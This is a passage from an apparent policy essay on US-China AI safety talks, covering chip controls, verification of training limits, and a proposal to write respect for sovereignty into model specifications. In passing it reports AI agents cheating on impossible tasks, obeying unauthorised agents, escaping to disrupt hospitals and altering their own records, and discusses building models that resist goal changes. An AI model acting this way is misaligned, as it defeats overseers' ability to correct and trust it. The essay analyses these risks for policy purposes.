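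McGuire's point explains why an incident channel is so much easier to agree on than a limit on development. A warning about a hospital doesn't change who is ahead, but it is hard to design a limit that doesn't favour one country. If both countries stopped training new frontier models tomorrow, the United States would keep its lead, and Chinese officials would have good reason to call the agreement a trap. If both could train models up to the level of the best American one but no further, China could catch up and the American lead would disappear.

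American officials also fear a trap. The Los Angeles Times reports that in past negotiations over trade and cybersecurity, Beijing claimed to be behind and won concessions that Washington later regretted. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, wants American negotiators to have "clear-eyed expectations". Aalok Mehta of the think tank CSIS said in May that American policymakers had almost no support for formal talks with China on governing AI because they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race.

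Bessent wants both to cooperate with China on AI safety and to keep America's lead. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. Ten days later he told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. These aims are compatible, since a country can want a better army than its neighbour's and still want a telephone line to that neighbour. But together they mean that Washington will offer only cooperation that doesn't reduce its lead.

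Chinese officials most want to discuss chip controls, and the American government shows no sign of trading them for cooperation on safety. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the rule of 16 November. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that the United States needed to take concrete steps to undo the harm (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but doubted that it would change America's choice to compete (NDTV, *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*).

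The two sides have also disagreed about what the danger is. Sullivan says the Chinese are "not as AGI-pilled" as the Americans and found talk of losing control rather abstract. Remler doubts they are so indifferent, since many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". The two sides have at least moved closer on this since Geneva, now that Xi himself brings up human control.

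### What could they share?

Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's CSET calls a conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit". Each side would explain which dangers worry it and what it is doing about them at home.

They could go further without helping each other build stronger models. OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face attack that agents may cheat when a task is impossible, and that they may follow orders from other agents that have no authority to give them. A Chinese developer that heard this could check its own agents for the same faults, and it would learn almost nothing about training a larger model. Americans would also be safer, because an escaped Chinese agent could shut down a hospital in Ohio.

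Other safety knowledge is harder to share. A complete set of hacking tests could help a developer train a better hacker, and a model's results on those tests would show a rival how dangerous the model was. Some safety techniques also make a model more useful. An American official would have to judge whether sharing each technique would make Chinese AI safer faster than it made it stronger. A method of spotting when a model has altered its own records probably would, but a new training method that makes agents more reliable at everything may well not.

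### Could anyone check a limit on training?

A promise not to train models above a certain size would need extensive inspections as well as talks. Suppose the two governments banned any training run that used more computing than 100,000 advanced chips can do in ten days. A country that hid 5,000 chips could reach the limit in 200 days if the smaller cluster were equally efficient. Inspectors would therefore have to account for nearly all of a country's advanced chips, including those in ordinary commercial data centres, and find out what they were being used for.

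Patell and Guest (2026) write in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a government that promises not to build a certain kind of AI has to show both that its known systems lack the forbidden abilities and that it has no systems hidden from its rival. The methods for checking known systems are still immature, and they work worst when a developer wants to keep its techniques secret, as every leading developer does. To rule out hidden systems, a rival might have to track large amounts of computing power inside the other country. Engineers have proposed chips that would enforce limits themselves, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take "several years" to develop.

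It's hard to imagine either government accepting such inspections soon. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says that people in Washington ask whether China's focus on applications is a "fake out" for an AGI programme "hidden in the mountains". Inspections could never completely satisfy someone with that suspicion, because inspectors could always have missed a site. They could still make a secret programme smaller, slower and more expensive, which may be enough if the advantage from cheating is modest.

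### Writing sovereignty into a model specification

Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, and Guest, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, are mainly interested in a different promise, that the United States would not use a lead in AI to destroy the Chinese state. Even if the United States is going to get far ahead whatever China does, it could try to convince Chinese leaders of this, so that they had less reason to attack its data centres first. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint. They think it would serve American interests, since the United States would suffer badly in such a war even if it won. They point out that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the peace with the Soviet Union rather than to win a war against it.

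An aggressive government would make the same promise as a peaceful one, and spending a lot of money to prove good intentions doesn't help either. If a peaceful government would pay $50 billion to avoid being attacked on its way to dominance, an aggressive one would pay more, because it also expects to enjoy the dominance. A signal is useful only if an aggressive government would lose more by sending it than a peaceful one would. One speculative option is for the United States to place valuable assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word, although a country about to dominate the world might not mind losing them.

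Intentions can also change. At the start of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge of things", they would never have a problem, but Trump has two years left in office. A Chinese planner has to think about the next president, and about how any president might behave with a power that nobody has held before.

One of the more practical ideas in *Demonstrating Restraint* is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the model specifications of American AI. The United States has already promised such respect in the United Nations Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. In the modest version, developers would add the principle to their specifications and train their models to follow it. This would signal American intentions, even if Americans could get round the training. In the ambitious version, every American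 system would always refuse to help destroy another state, so the government couldn't use AI for that purpose.

China could verify the easiest part of this from Beijing. Its officials could read the published specifications and ask the public models to plan an attack on China's nuclear forces. That would show whether the public models refuse, at least when tested. The officials still would not know what the Pentagon's versions did, because anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply train the refusals away. Chinese inspectors would need continuing access to classified American systems to be sure that nobody had done so.

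Even that access would leave large gaps. A model might refuse to plan an attack but improve a sensor that officers then use to find Chinese submarines. It might also help build a successor without that principle. Patell and Guest suggest that each generation could refuse to work on the next unless it inherited the guarantee. But they warn that this would be very hard to achieve and would mean building systems that resist changes to their goals, the opposite of the corrigibility that safety researchers want.

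The word "sovereignty" is also a problem because of Taiwan. At Shenzhen, Xi told Trump to "do the right thing" about the island. An American officer who asked a model to help defend Taiwan would believe he was protecting an ally's freedom, but Beijing would see a violation of Chinese sovereignty. The specification would have to adopt one of these views, and one that reassured Beijing would probably be unacceptable in Washington.

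Chinese officials would also have read about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over two exceptions to military use. A clause that forbids helping to destroy a rival state could restrict the Pentagon in a war more than either exception, so Beijing would have little reason to expect the clause to survive the first serious crisis.

The ambitious version fails, since China could not verify it and American developers don't yet know how to build it. The modest version might still do some good, because Chinese leaders are uncertain about several things. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they would attack only if they saw more than a 20% chance that the United States would destroy their state. They think it 50% likely that AI will give the Americans the power to do it, and 60% likely that the Americans would then use it, so the overall risk is 30%. A package of reassurances that lowered the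 60% to 35% would reduce the overall risk to 17.5%, and they would hold back. If they were certain that the power was coming, the same package would leave the risk at 35%, and they would attack. This example illustrates why Patell and Guest think restraint is more feasible while both sides remain unsure, and why it would be a mistake to start reassuring China only once the Americans were about to win.

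A specification alone is unlikely to change anyone's estimate by 25 points, because a company can rewrite it quickly. The principle would count for more if Congress required it by law for military systems and had inspectors general check compliance. Chinese officials couldn't see the classified results, but they could follow the debate and the vote, and would notice if a later Congress repealed the law.
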